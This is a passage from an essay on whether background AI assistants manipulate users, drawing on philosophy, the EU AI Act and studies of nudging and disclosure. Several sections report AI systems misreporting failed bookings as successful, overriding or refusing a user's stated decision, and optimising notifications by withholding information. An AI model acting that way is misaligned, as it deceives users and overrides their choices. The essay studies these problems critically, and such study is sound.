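Even the requested message can be manipulative. Suppose the phone's maker left the choice of wording to a bandit algorithm rewarded when people took walks. The algorithm would have kept whichever wording got the most people to walk, whether or not it gave them a reason to. The line about the rain does give a reason, but only by luck. If the maker never checked whether it did, the maker acted manipulatively by Klenk's definition, even though the owner asked for help and received a true and useful message.

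Klenk anticipates the objection that his account counts too much as manipulation, including a great deal of ordinary selling. He replies that manipulation isn't always wrong, and that whether a careless influence is acceptable is a separate question. The reply works, but it makes calling an influence manipulative less useful, because an owner who learns that the walk message was manipulative in Klenk's sense still has to find out whether it was acceptable.

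### Where the accounts agree

The table shows the most plausible verdict of each account on whether the message is manipulative.

| Version | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Faulty mental state (Noggle) | Carelessness about reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | No | No | No | Only if the maker ignored whether the wording gives a reason |
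| Tired | Yes | Yes | Only if the owner acts against their own judgement | Yes |
| Insurer | Yes | Unclear | Probably not | Yes, if any wording that worked would have done |
| Invitation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A notification can be manipulative even if everything it says is true. The invitation message is manipulative on all four accounts, and it would still be if it said only "Rain starts at 21:00". That sentence is true, but it would work by keeping the owner's attention on the weather while the phone withheld the friend's message.

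They disagree most about the insurer's message. Noggle and Sunstein look mainly at how the owner is thinking, and the owner may be thinking clearly about whether to go for a walk. Klenk looks at the sender's attitude, and Susser and colleagues look at what the sender has concealed. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) combines concerns about the recipient and the sender, singling out assistants that subvert people's deliberation in a non-transparent way that could be expected to favour the AI, its designers or a third party. The insurer is a third party that gains, but it is hard to say that a single accurate line has subverted a rested owner's deliberation.

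Barnhill has suggested that for many practical purposes, whether the word "manipulation" applies matters less than which feature of the influence prompted the charge and whether that feature is a problem. This seems the best approach to the insurer's message. The owner can object to a concealed payment as a conflict of interest without first settling how to define manipulation. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen goes further and doubts that manipulation has a strict definition. In his 2025 book he treats it as a matter of degree, depending on features such as how open the influence is, whether it exploits a vulnerability, and how far it departs from what people expect in the situation. On this view, a phone that combined the tired evening, the insurer's payment and the missing invitation would be more manipulative than a phone that did only one of these things.

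### Whether software without intentions can manipulate

Susser and colleagues add the condition that somebody must intend to hide the influence, which could excuse most background assistants. They reason that people expect to be unaware of some causes of their experience, but don't expect anyone to be meddling. In the case of the tired and invitation messages, perhaps nobody decided to meddle. An engineer chose to reward walks, and the algorithm learned that tired evenings and missing invitations lead to more of them.

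The encyclopedia discusses an algorithm of this sort, which tries different notifications and keeps those that increase a targeted behaviour. Philosophers have defended several views of it, including the extreme view that the algorithm does not manipulate because manipulation requires an intention and it has none. On that view, holding back the friend's invitation would be manipulative if an employee thought of doing it but not if the software learned to do it, although the owner misses the same evening in both cases. Some philosophers soften this view by saying that technology manipulates in a looser sense, or exerts "manipulation-like" influence.

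At the other extreme, Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* treats the algorithm itself as the manipulator and argues for a concept of manipulation that doesn't require intentions. An algorithm selects what it shows people for the reaction it is likely to produce, whereas the looks of others they happen to see influence them all the time but have nothing to do with how they are likely to react. An advantage of this view is that investigators can examine what the software selects, and which reactions it selects for, without having to prove what particular engineers had in mind.

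Klenk's account gives a third answer, since software can influence people without any regard for their reasons. In 2021 he suspected that machines might be able to influence people only in this way, because most of them could not understand what it is for one thing to be a reason for another. That argument is weaker now that a language model can write a decent case for and against a walk in the rain. But the bandit algorithm that chooses which sentence to send still records only whether the owner went for the walk.

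*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) said only that nobody could rule out AI systems learning to manipulate people without their designers intending it. Williams and colleagues have since produced an example with simulated users. Their model learned to report failed bookings as successful because its training rewarded approval, although nobody had told it to lie.

These results make it harder for a designer to claim to be surprised by the software's influence. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that even a human manipulator doesn't have to plan to mislead anyone, but only has to aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. A phone maker fits this description if it rewards its software for getting the owner to walk and never checks how the software does it. The maker can therefore be responsible even if its engineers never intended to mislead the owner.

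A missing invitation doesn't always involve recklessness. If the friend wrote "my sofa misses you" and the software failed to recognise an invitation, that is an ordinary error. It becomes more serious if the reward helps the error persist. Owners who don't hear about invitations go for more walks, so a system that is rewarded for walks is not rewarded for getting better at spotting invitations. A maker that notices this and doesn't fix it has begun to benefit from the owner's ignorance.

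"The maker" may also be several companies. Jenkins and colleagues observe that a single agent may combine a model, tools, memory and other software from different suppliers, which makes it hard to identify who controlled a decision. They write that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for putting things right. A company that only supplied the language model for drafting the walk message might have none of these. The insurer knows what it is paying for but can't see what happens on individual evenings. The phone's maker chose the reward, has the logs and can change the software, so it seems to bear most of the responsibility. This is still true if we call the algorithm the manipulator, because an algorithm can't compensate anybody or rewrite its own reward.

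### The legal test in Article 5

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative AI. The Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 and require a case-by-case assessment, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's annual global turnover (Pingen, 2025).

The ban covers placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it, so a phone's assistant is within its scope. A practice is illegal only if it meets all four conditions below.

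| Condition | Closest philosophical idea | The walk messages |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Hidden influence; faulty beliefs | Invitation: arguably deceptive. Tired and insurer: open to argument. Requested: no |
| The objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Too little reflection | Invitation: plausible. Tired: possible. Insurer: doubtful |
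| People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken | Manipulation as something that has to succeed | Hard to show for one evening |
| The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | None of the four accounts | Normally absent |

The European Commission published guidelines on these conditions in February 2025. They are not binding (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*), and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

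"Subliminal" is a narrower term than the hidden influence Susser and colleagues describe. The Act refers to techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", such as an image that flashes by too fast to notice. A lock-screen message stays on the screen until the phone's owner has read it, but the owner can't see how it was selected, so a regulator would probably have to rely on the other two kinds of technique in the Act.

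Lawyers mostly think the word "purposefully" in the ban doesn't require a person who intends to manipulate. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even without such an intention, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) finds the same position in the guidelines. The Act's wording supports this reading, since a system can be banned for either its objective or its effect. The law therefore avoids most of the philosophical dispute about intentions. It applies to the companies that provide or use a system, and a phone maker couldn't escape the ban simply by showing that its software had developed a manipulative technique without being programmed to.

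The third condition requires evidence about what would have happened without the message, which is nearly impossible to obtain for one owner on one evening. But the Act also covers distorting the behaviour of a *group* of persons, which a micro-randomised trial can measure. If a company runs such trials to improve its notifications, the results may be the best evidence against it.

Significant harm is the condition that excludes most notifications. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists the guidelines' criteria for assessing harm: its severity, context and cumulative effects, scale, duration and reversibility, and the vulnerability of the people affected. An owner who went for a walk and missed an evening with a friend has lost something, but the two can meet next week. The guidelines exclude uses that are unlikely to cause significant harm, so all four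 walk messages are legal under Article 5(1)(a), including the one that is wrong according to every account in the previous table.

The neighbouring ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities only if they are due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The owner's ordinary tiredness isn't one of these, and this ban also requires significant harm.

No philosophical account makes harm part of the definition in this way, and rightly, since people can object to being manipulated for their own benefit. But legislators have other things to consider. Sunstein supports a legal right not to be manipulated, but warns in *Manipulation* (2025) that it could easily be too vague or too broad. He would start with the worst practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. His warning seems sound when the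 penalty can reach 7% of turnover. A ban based on Klenk's definition, for example, would cover much of the advertising industry, whereas under the Commission's guidelines personalised advertising is "not inherently manipulative" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*).

The same technique can therefore be legal or illegal depending on what it is used to sell. Suppose the phone held back a bank's overdraft warning, waited until midnight, and suggested a bet to someone with gambling debts. The technique would be the same as with the friend's invitation, but the likely loss could now be severe and hard to reverse, so Article 5 might well apply.

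This test is hardest to apply when many people each lose a little. If suggestions timed for evenings when owners are tired led each of 10 million owners to spend an extra £2 a month, each would lose £24 a year, and together they would lose £240 million. A regulator could point out that the Act mentions harm to a group of persons and that the guidelines count scale and cumulative effects. The company could answer that no single owner suffered significant harm. Each side could cite the guidelines, so the Court of Justice would have to decide.

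## What many small influences do to a person's autonomy

Suppose a phone's maker takes no money from insurers or restaurants, and its assistant sends only messages that are honest, useful and free of manipulation. The phone's owner gets ten messages a day, such as a reminder to leave for the dentist, a suggestion to call a brother, or a note that the rain will stop at four. Each message is hard to object to on its own, but together they let somebody else's software direct the owner's attention ten times a day.

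### Ten messages a day

Suppose each message has a 3% chance of changing what the owner does. Ten messages a day would then change an average of 0.3 actions daily, or about 110 a year. On about three days in four, no message would change anything (0.97^10 ≈ 0.74), so the owner could honestly say that the phone makes little difference. Across ten million owners, the messages would change three million actions a day.

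Small things such as the weather, a colleague's remark or a shop window can already change what people do, but they push in different directions. If each of the 110 changes were equally likely to send the owner out or keep them in, they would mostly cancel out, typically leaving about ten more of one than the other. If a single model has learned to favour evenings out, all 110 could send the owner out. The same model also serves the other owners, so a change to its reward could redirect many of the three million daily choices at once.

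The average may also hide large differences between people. If one owner in ten changes a choice after 30% of messages and the rest never do, the total is still three million altered choices a day, but each susceptible owner makes more than a thousand of them a year.

This arithmetic counts every change, including any that help the owner. An owner who would have forgotten a dentist appointment is probably glad of the reminder. Whether the other changes reduce the owner's autonomy depends on what the owner was trying to do and who chose the direction of those changes.

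### Danaher's way of sorting the objections

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), sorts the common objections to AI assistants into three groups: they may weaken people's mental abilities, undermine their autonomy, or spoil personal relationships by automating things that people should do for one another. He thinks none is decisive against assistants in general, and that whether the objections hold depends on the task.

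Danaher assesses the threat to autonomy using three conditions from the philosopher Joseph Raz. An autonomous choice has a rationale the person can understand, comes from an adequate range of worthwhile options, and is free from coercion and manipulation. The walk message meets the first condition reasonably well, because coming rain is an understandable reason to go out now, even if the owner can't tell why the software mentioned it. Danaher thinks assistants may increase autonomy under the second condition by narrowing down an unmanageable number of films or restaurants. He finds the third condition hardest, but argues that constantly adjusted nudges differ from ordinary ones only in degree.

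These conditions work better for one choice than for 110. A person could have an understandable reason and good alternatives for every choice, and not be manipulated into any of them, while somebody else determined the overall pattern. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, raises a related worry that because people can reason well while being nudged, designers can rely on them to guide themselves towards the designers' ends.

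Danaher also has in mind an assistant that someone has given a target, such as finding the best restaurant nearby, whereas a background assistant often has to guess the target. But his practical advice still applies. He suggests avoiding an assistant if you don't have an overwhelming number of options and you find its provider's commercial motives or centralised power abhorrent. Someone with a free evening may have only four or five realistic options, so they don't need much help choosing and can turn down an assistant if they object to its provider.

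### Paternalism about means and about ends

Thaler and Sunstein call their approach *libertarian paternalism*. It is libertarian because it leaves people's options open, and paternalist because it steers them towards what is good for them by their own standards. A satnav that suggests a faster road to an address the driver entered is paternalistic about means at most, while a phone that nudges its owner to walk more, a goal its owner didn't set, is paternalistic about ends.

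Most reminders help people achieve goals they already have. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, gives "your bill is due" as an example of a nudge and describes how educative nudges can overcome inertia. Someone who gets the bill reminder already wants to pay and needs only the information.

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Bryan Welch think even helping people achieve their own goals can reduce their autonomy. *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes their 2010 paper, which compares an employer who offers a voluntary pension with one who designs a pension scheme around employees' known weaknesses, for example by making enrolment the default. The voluntary pension mainly adds an option, whereas the second scheme pushes employees towards saving without persuading them. Employees in the second scheme are as free as before but have less autonomy, which Hausman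 and Welch define as control over "their own evaluations and deliberation". They also think a government that treats its citizens this way shows them too little respect.

Their most extreme example is a government that flashes "Brush your teeth!" on television too briefly for viewers to notice. They think that if this worked, it might threaten liberty more than fining drivers who don't wear seat belts, because a driver who buckles up to avoid a fine has still decided to do so.

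Much of the best reply comes from Hausman and Welch themselves, who accept that some nudges, such as a cooling-off period after a purchase, counteract poor decision-making without favouring either option. A reminder about a dentist's appointment does favour keeping it, but the owner chose that aim by booking. Remembering the appointment doesn't seem to give the owner less control over their own deliberation.

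The reply is less convincing when the software infers the aim. Defenders of nudging often say that it serves the preferences people would have if they corrected their mistakes. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points out that this conflicts with behavioural economics' own finding that people don't have a stable ranking of their options. At breakfast, a phone's owner may want to walk more, but by evening want to stay on the sofa. If the software acts on the breakfast preference, it favours one of the owner's aims over another, and nothing in the data shows that the favoured aim is the real one.

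### How an assistant can increase autonomy

Some philosophers think that people are autonomous when their everyday desires agree with their desires about what kind of person to be. An owner who asks for help with walking more has decided, at least for now, to be someone who walks more. On this view, a message that gets them to take a walk increases their autonomy.

Danaher writes that he was bad at budgeting and found it mind-numbingly boring. Then his bank began to sort his spending automatically, display it clearly and suggest ways to save. He became more aware of what he spent and saved more each month. People who are short of money or time may have even more to gain, because scarcity takes up much of their attention and an assistant could relieve some of that burden. Sunstein likewise argues that nudges can promote autonomy by letting people ignore subjects that bore or irritate them.

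Defenders of nudging add that no arrangement of choices is neutral. Sunstein (2015) argues in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* that people always exercise their agency within some choice architecture, so its presence alone can't deprive them of agency. Danaher extends the point to culture and history, which shape everyone's preferences without their consent. Hausman and Welch reply that it still matters whether someone shapes a choice on purpose, because deliberate shaping "imposes the will of one agent on another".

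The argument that influence is inevitable is stronger for summaries, which have to leave something out, than for suggestions, which the phone doesn't have to make. But silence also has consequences, especially for someone who has come to rely on reminders, so the maker can't avoid responsibility by sending nothing.

Helping people keep their resolutions also becomes a problem when they change their minds. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied assistants that let their picture of a user override the user's latest instruction. In the experiment, 360 Americans worked with an AI assistant on a letter urging others to back a fictional start-up. They later decided to withdraw their own investment and asked for a cancellation letter. The researchers had scripted the assistant's replies, and for 60 participants it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment. Three-quarters of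 this group sent it, including 11 people who reported that their final intention was to cancel.

Real models made similar substitutions. Yang had six models help a simulated founder talk through taking a company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out the decision cleanly. In 36, the model wrote an email that changed the decision to a pause or delay, and in the other 45 it withheld the email or refused to write it.

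Yang contrasts this with a programmer who wanted to learn by doing and told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for some, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. The programmer had authorised the assistant to enforce the earlier rule. These examples were all conversations, but a background assistant with a long memory could make the same mistake. It could tell an owner who has given up running, "You usually run on Thursdays," which is true of their past habits but may not fit the person they now want to be.

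### Losing practice

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that the inventor of writing has found "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding". Danaher compares this complaint with the writer Nicholas Carr's argument that people who hand over mental work lose the ability to do it. Carr cites evidence that people remember material better when they have worked harder to learn it.

Carr also cites an experiment with a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. Some people used software that showed which moves were allowed, and others got no help. The people with help were faster at first, but those without it eventually solved the puzzles more efficiently and made fewer wrong moves. Eight months later, those without help remembered the solution better. This is suggestive, but solving a puzzle now and then over several months is quite different from getting reminders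 for years. A better test would be to turn off an assistant's reminders for randomly chosen weeks and compare how many appointments long-term users and new users forgot.

Danaher accepts that some loss of skill is plausible but denies that it is always bad. He is better off, for example, now that he no longer tries to track his spending in his head. His rule is to avoid assistance when a task is valuable in itself, the loss of ability is likely to spread widely, and the practical benefits are slight. Remembering a dentist's appointment doesn't meet the first condition, since few people find it rewarding. Planning a holiday may meet it for some people but not others.

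Noticing other people's needs is probably the most valuable of these skills. The philosopher Evan Selinger argues that an affectionate message can matter because the sender was thinking of the recipient at that moment. Danaher takes this argument seriously but applies it only to acts whose main value lies in conscious attention. A reminder to call a brother doesn't make the call insincere, and the brother may be pleased to get it. But if every call follows a reminder, the phone's owner may stop noticing when the brother has gone quiet, and the phone might not detect it either.

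An assistant's design can affect whether people learn a skill from using it. The scientist David Krakauer, whom Danaher also discusses, contrasts the abacus with the calculator. Skilled abacus users can do sums without the abacus because they have learned to picture it, while calculator users gain no such ability. Similarly, a phone that shows its owner the whole week each Sunday evening gives them some practice in planning, while a "leave now" notification gets them out the door on time without that practice.

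### Attention and decisional privacy

*Decisional privacy* is protection from unwanted interference in one's decisions, including comments and advice. It differs from privacy in the usual sense, which is people's control over who knows what about them. What counts as unwanted depends on the relationship. A doctor may reasonably ask a patient about drinking, but most people would be annoyed if a supermarket cashier asked, even though the cashier has seen them buy alcohol.

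A phone could send "Wine on four nights this week" to an owner who never asked for advice about drinking. This would involve the phone's maker in a decision that the owner may consider none of the company's business, even if the message were accurate, good for the owner's health, and left the owner free to keep drinking. Keeping the data encrypted on the phone wouldn't remove this objection, because the objection is to the message rather than to who can see the data.

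The message also briefly controls what the owner pays attention to. Hausman and Welch's idea of autonomy seems to cover this, since people can't fully control their deliberation if somebody else keeps choosing the subject.

The best reply is that people often welcome interference. They ask friends to stop them ordering another drink, and they turn on assistants because they want interruptions at the right time. An assistant can also protect attention, since an owner who trusts it to remind them of a dentist appointment doesn't need to keep the appointment in mind all morning. This reply is persuasive for subjects the owner has handed over to the assistant. General permission to send "helpful suggestions" less clearly covers drinking, and it would be sensible for the assistant to leave such subjects alone until the owner raises them.

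Even welcome help can gradually change how people spend their time. *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults*, by London, Razin and colleagues, points out that an assistant makes some activities easier than others, and people may drift towards the easier ones. A phone can detect a restaurant booking or a low step count, but probably not that its owner has been meaning to write a song. If the owner writes fewer songs as a result, London and colleagues would call this undue influence, even though nobody intended it. They recommend checking periodically whether the assistant supports the activities its users value most.

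### Power that nobody misuses

The maker in this example is honest, but it could change the software tomorrow. According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, people are unfree whenever somebody has an uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices, where "uncontrolled" means that the people subject to the power don't control it. This is so even if the person who has the power never uses it. A tenant whose landlord could evict them on a whim has to stay on good terms with the landlord, even a kind one.

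Interference that a person controls does not make them unfree. *The Power to Nudge* (Schmidt, 2017) uses Pettit's example of someone who wants to eat less sugar and gives their partner the key to the sweet cupboard, but can get it back with 24 hours' notice. A person can also have control without using it, like a rider who lets the horse wander but could pull on the reins.

An owner who can switch the assistant off seems to have this kind of control, but will find it harder to do without the assistant after relying on it for five years and losing the habit of keeping a diary. This loss of practice adds to the maker's power because it makes leaving harder. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* similarly warns against relationships with assistants that rest on unwarranted "material dependence".

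Schmidt argues that governments can nudge without dominating their citizens if a watchful person could detect the nudges with reasonable effort, and if elections, courts and campaign groups keep them under control. Companies' nudges usually meet neither condition. He concludes that people who worry about domination should often want more public nudging, to counteract or replace companies' nudges. A government could also require companies to use better default settings, or threaten to regulate.

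Danaher is less worried about companies. He points out that the Church had enormous influence over ordinary Europeans' choices for centuries, and that a few well-known companies are easier to hold to account than many obscure ones. His example is the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the use of Facebook data to influence voters. But accountability starts only when somebody discovers the problem. If a maker redirected 1% of the three million altered choices in the illustration, that would be 30,000 choices a day. Each owner would see only their own few messages, and outsiders would need the company's logs to notice.

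London and colleagues propose that providers of such intimate assistance should have *fiduciary* duties, meaning they must put the user's interests before their own, as doctors must with patients. They argue that users, like patients, are vulnerable and unable to supervise the help they receive. A legal duty would give owners and courts some control over how the maker uses its power to change the software, though the maker would keep that power.

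### What a summary can miss

An assistant can also reduce people's autonomy by misunderstanding what they have agreed to. London and colleagues imagine Ann, a woman in her seventies whose memory is getting worse. Her doctor suspects diabetes, orders blood tests, and says she will need to see an eye specialist if her sugar is high. The doctor, who urged her to see a dietitian at several earlier visits, now brings up sweets again but doesn't explicitly mention a dietitian. Ann answers, "If you think it will help, what do I have to lose?"

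The doctor correctly takes this as agreement to see the dietitian. A summary could accurately record the tests and the eye specialist but leave out the dietitian, because Ann's commitment depends on earlier visits and she made it by asking a question. London and colleagues call this a lack of *moral discernment*, a failure to notice something morally relevant or how important it is. Promises matter morally because they give other people a claim on what someone does. If Ann relies on the summary, she may break her word to the doctor and neglect her own health without having decided to do either.

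Calendars raise the same problem. Ann has a medical appointment at ten and arranges to have breakfast with her daughter first. She then learns that she must fast for twelve hours before the appointment. The events don't overlap, so a check for double bookings would miss the conflict. A human carer would probably move the meal to lunchtime.

The paper dates from 2023, and a current language model could plausibly detect the conflict with breakfast. It might also interpret Ann's question correctly if it had records of the earlier visits. It would have more trouble if she had agreed with a nod, or if the crucial conversation had happened while her phone was in another room.

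London and colleagues argue that asking Ann to check the summary can defeat the purpose of the assistant. If the software asks her about every possible promise, she may spend more effort answering than she would have spent taking notes. If it asks only about uncertain cases, it will miss the promises it failed to detect. Keeping a recording doesn't solve this either, because Ann would have no reason to listen to it unless she knew something was missing.

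Suppose, using invented numbers, that a summary saves five minutes per conversation, that checking it against the recording takes four, and that one summary in fifty omits a commitment. Ann would have to spend 200 minutes checking to find one omission, most of the 250 minutes the summaries had saved. That may be worthwhile for medical appointments but not for chats with neighbours. London and colleagues suggest that the reliability an assistant needs should depend on the stakes. But somebody has to judge which conversations are important, and Ann turned to the assistant partly because she finds such judgements difficult.

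## Whether disclosure, consent and user controls work

A background assistant designed to go unnoticed can't announce every influence it has. If it sent ten messages a day, each with an explanation that took fifteen seconds to read, the user would spend about fifteen hours a year reading explanations. The explanations would also interrupt the user, and they wouldn't cover the messages the assistant withheld, such as a reminder about an unanswered letter from the bank.

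Providers therefore have to disclose selectively. They can describe their methods once on a settings page, or explain a message only when the user asks. They can also offer controls, such as a limit on the number of messages, that protect people who never read an explanation.

### Disclosing the method or the instance

In *The Ethics of Nudge*, the philosopher Luc Bovens (2008) distinguishes two kinds of transparency about nudges. *Type interference transparency* means telling people which kinds of technique will influence them. *Token interference transparency* means people can recognise each use of a technique as it happens.

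Bovens imagines a government that tries to reduce obesity by splicing pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, too briefly for viewers to notice. Even if the government announced beforehand that it uses subliminal images, viewers couldn't tell when they were seeing one. In a cafeteria that puts the healthy food first, a student can look along the counter and see the order. Thaler and Sunstein accept the cafeteria but reject subliminal images, even announced ones, and Bovens thinks this difference in visibility explains why.

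He requires only that a watchful person *could* recognise each nudge and object to it. Everyone must be able to do this, not only experts with special equipment, because this ability protects the minority who never agreed to the nudging. He doesn't ask the cafeteria to put up a sign explaining the order of the dishes. Such techniques "work best in the dark", he writes, so a sign might weaken them.

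A settings page that says "We use your activity to personalise suggestions" discloses the type of influence. For instances, the walk message probably fails even Bovens's modest condition. The student in the cafeteria can see the cake at the far end of the counter, but the phone's owner can't see the other suggestions that the software considered, or the times it rejected. Even a watchful owner would need the maker's logs to find out, and those are a kind of special equipment. A record that the owner could open, listing what the software showed, what it held back and why, would bring the phone much closer to the cafeteria's level of transparency.

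Hansen and Jespersen (2013) use a stricter test in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*. They call a nudge transparent if people can reasonably be expected to work out both its aim and its means from the nudge itself. They combine this test with a distinction between nudges that engage reflective thinking and those that work automatically. In each cell below, the first example is theirs and the second applies the scheme to a phone.

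| | People can work out the aim and means | People can't work them out |
|---|---|---|
| Engages reflection | A seat-belt alarm; "Dentist at 15:00, leave now" | Clever framing of medical risks; the walk message |
| Works automatically | Relaxing music as passengers board a plane; a buzz that makes the owner look at the phone | Smaller plates in a cafeteria; a button placed where the thumb already rests |

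Hansen and Jespersen label the top-right cell "manipulation of choice". The walk message belongs there because an owner might guess that it encourages a walk, but not that software chose 19:40 and these two facts for their effect. *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation* later revises the definition to require that people can also infer who is behind the nudge. This matters when an insurer pays for each walk, because the insurer's involvement is the main thing the owner doesn't know.

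Hansen and Jespersen also dispute the claim that nudges work best when people don't notice them. Some nudges, such as a sticker beside a light switch, work because people notice them. They expect disclosure to weaken a nudge mainly when people don't share its aim, so disclosure would usefully filter out those nudges. They accept that requiring every nudge to be fully visible would be too demanding, since a cafeteria has to use plates of some size and diners rarely notice how the size affects them.

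### Experiments on disclosed nudges

In *Warning* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested disclosure on an unusually serious choice. They asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records which treatments someone would want if too ill to say. Some forms came with answers that put comfort first already ticked, and others with answers that favored prolonging life as far as possible, even if that meant more pain.

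In *Warning*, the researchers told half the participants about the ticked answers before they filled in the form. They told the other half afterwards, then let them fill it in again. According to slides by Hagmann (2014), one of the researchers, the disclosure also explained that another group had the opposite answers ticked, so nobody had reason to take the ticks as medical advice. The ticked answers still influenced people's choices.

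In a 2018 laboratory study by Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, participants in Germany and the Netherlands could donate real money from a €10 fee to an environmental cause, with a default of €8. Telling them about the default had no significant effect on their donations and didn't make the default seem more manipulative.

Later experiments mostly had similar results. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews them and finds that disclosure almost never weakened a nudge. Among the studies of defaults with real stakes, Michaelsen found one exception, in which the share of people who donated some of a 50-cent bonus fell from 62% to 50% after disclosure.

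In the meta-analysis *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) pooled 117 effects from 23 publications and found that disclosed nudges changed behaviour somewhat more than undisclosed ones. This difference disappeared when they included only studies that also had a group with no nudge, although few studies did. Disclosure had no detectable effect on people's perceptions and intentions.

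These results apply only loosely to notifications. In the meta-analysis, 88% of the effects concerned defaults, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory. A default takes effect when people do nothing, so even people who learn about it have to make an effort to escape it. The walk message works only if the owner gets up, and people who learn about a notification like this can ignore it as easily as before.

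Michaelsen also notes that participants may have been trying to please the researchers. Many came from online panels, where researchers approve participants' work and sometimes their pay. The nudge often encouraged a favour, such as answering extra questions without pay, and one disclosure told people that going along with the nudge would guarantee that the researchers met their objectives. Participants could easily have read this as a request, and they had more reason to please the researchers than a phone's owner has to please its maker.

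### Why an effect can survive disclosure

The reassuring explanation is that people go along with a disclosed nudge because they agree with it. Two of the exceptions in Michaelsen's review fit this. In an imaginary apartment purchase, disclosure led people to choose fewer luxury extras but not fewer environmentally friendly ones. In a lottery experiment, it weakened a nudge towards the riskier bet. If disclosure leads people to resist only the nudges they disagree with, owners who keep going for walks after learning that the phone encourages walking probably want to walk.

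A less reassuring explanation is that many people don't take in the disclosure. In several studies, about half the participants or fewer could identify what it had said, even with multiple-choice answers. In two other studies, about a third of participants noticed a preselected option without a disclosure, and almost 60% noticed it when a message pointed it out.

Poor comprehension can hide an effect of disclosure. Suppose a nudge raises the share of people who donate from 40% to 60%, and disclosure halves that increase among those who understand it. If only half the people who see the disclosure understand it, the share falls from 60% to 55%. An experiment with 200 people in each group would detect that drop only about one time in six.

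The advance directives raise a different worry. Pre-ticking the comfort option led more people to choose comfort, and pre-ticking the option to prolong life led more people to choose that, so agreement with the nudge can't explain both results. Some participants' answers about how they wanted to die depended on which boxes someone else had ticked, even after they knew about the ticks. They may not have had a settled preference. If so, they learned from the disclosure that something had influenced them, but not what they would have chosen without it.

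Owners may likewise learn at 19:40 that the software picked that time because people are more likely to go out then, and still not know whether they want a walk.

De Marco and Douglas's *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* distinguishes whether people can see a nudge from whether they can easily resist it, two questions that this debate tends to merge. An owner with a sore knee can ignore the walk message without knowing how the software chose it. People may also know about an influence and still be unable to correct for it, as experiments with writing assistants suggest.

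### Warnings about biased writing suggestions

Autocomplete suggestions are unrequested messages, like notifications, although they arrive in the middle of a task. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Naaman and colleagues ran two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues such as the death penalty, some with an autocomplete assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, these people's own attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position, and most hadn't noticed its bias. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither approach prevented the shift.

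Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, offer a possible explanation. They interviewed 19 people while replaying each person's writing session, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions typically appeared after a two-second pause, often before the writer had finished thinking. Writers then judged the suggestion and built on it instead of coming up with their own idea. People who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even when the analysis accounted for the suggested text they had accepted.

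These writers felt fully in control, because they could edit or reject anything. They were right about the words but had overlooked where the ideas came from. A warning can make a writer distrust a suggested sentence, but it can't supply the idea that the writer would have had in a longer pause. (Bhat and colleagues didn't test warnings, so this connection is an inference.)

But warnings sometimes work. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, reading a campaign chatbot's instructions halved its influence. Those readers knew exactly what the bot would argue for and could argue back throughout the conversation. People only glance at a lock-screen message, so an equally specific disclosure might help less there.

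The wording of a disclosure can also influence people. In one experiment that Michaelsen describes, a disclosure message by itself changed behaviour more than the default it was meant to disclose. *Transparent by choice* reports two studies with 364 people, who complied more often with a digital default when its designers volunteered an explanation than when they supplied convoluted legal information. A phone maker could have its bandit algorithm test several honest explanations and keep the one that produced the most walks, in which case the maker would be choosing an accurate disclosure for its persuasive effect.

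Providers have some reason to disclose early. Michaelsen found that people tended to think worse of whoever had nudged them if they learned of the nudge only afterwards.

### Consent by purpose

If people can say in advance what help they want, consent to specific purposes, such as walking more or getting to appointments on time, would be more informative than a single permission for "helpful suggestions".

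A one-week study from Google DeepMind and Cornell University suggests that user controls can work, at least for writing. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave 16 employees of a large software company an editor in which they could create AI "partners". Participants described each partner's role, chose which events could trigger it (a pause, the end of a sentence or a text selection), and wrote a condition for when it should step in. One participant, who worked on pricing, wanted examples from the Indian market whenever the text turned to India.

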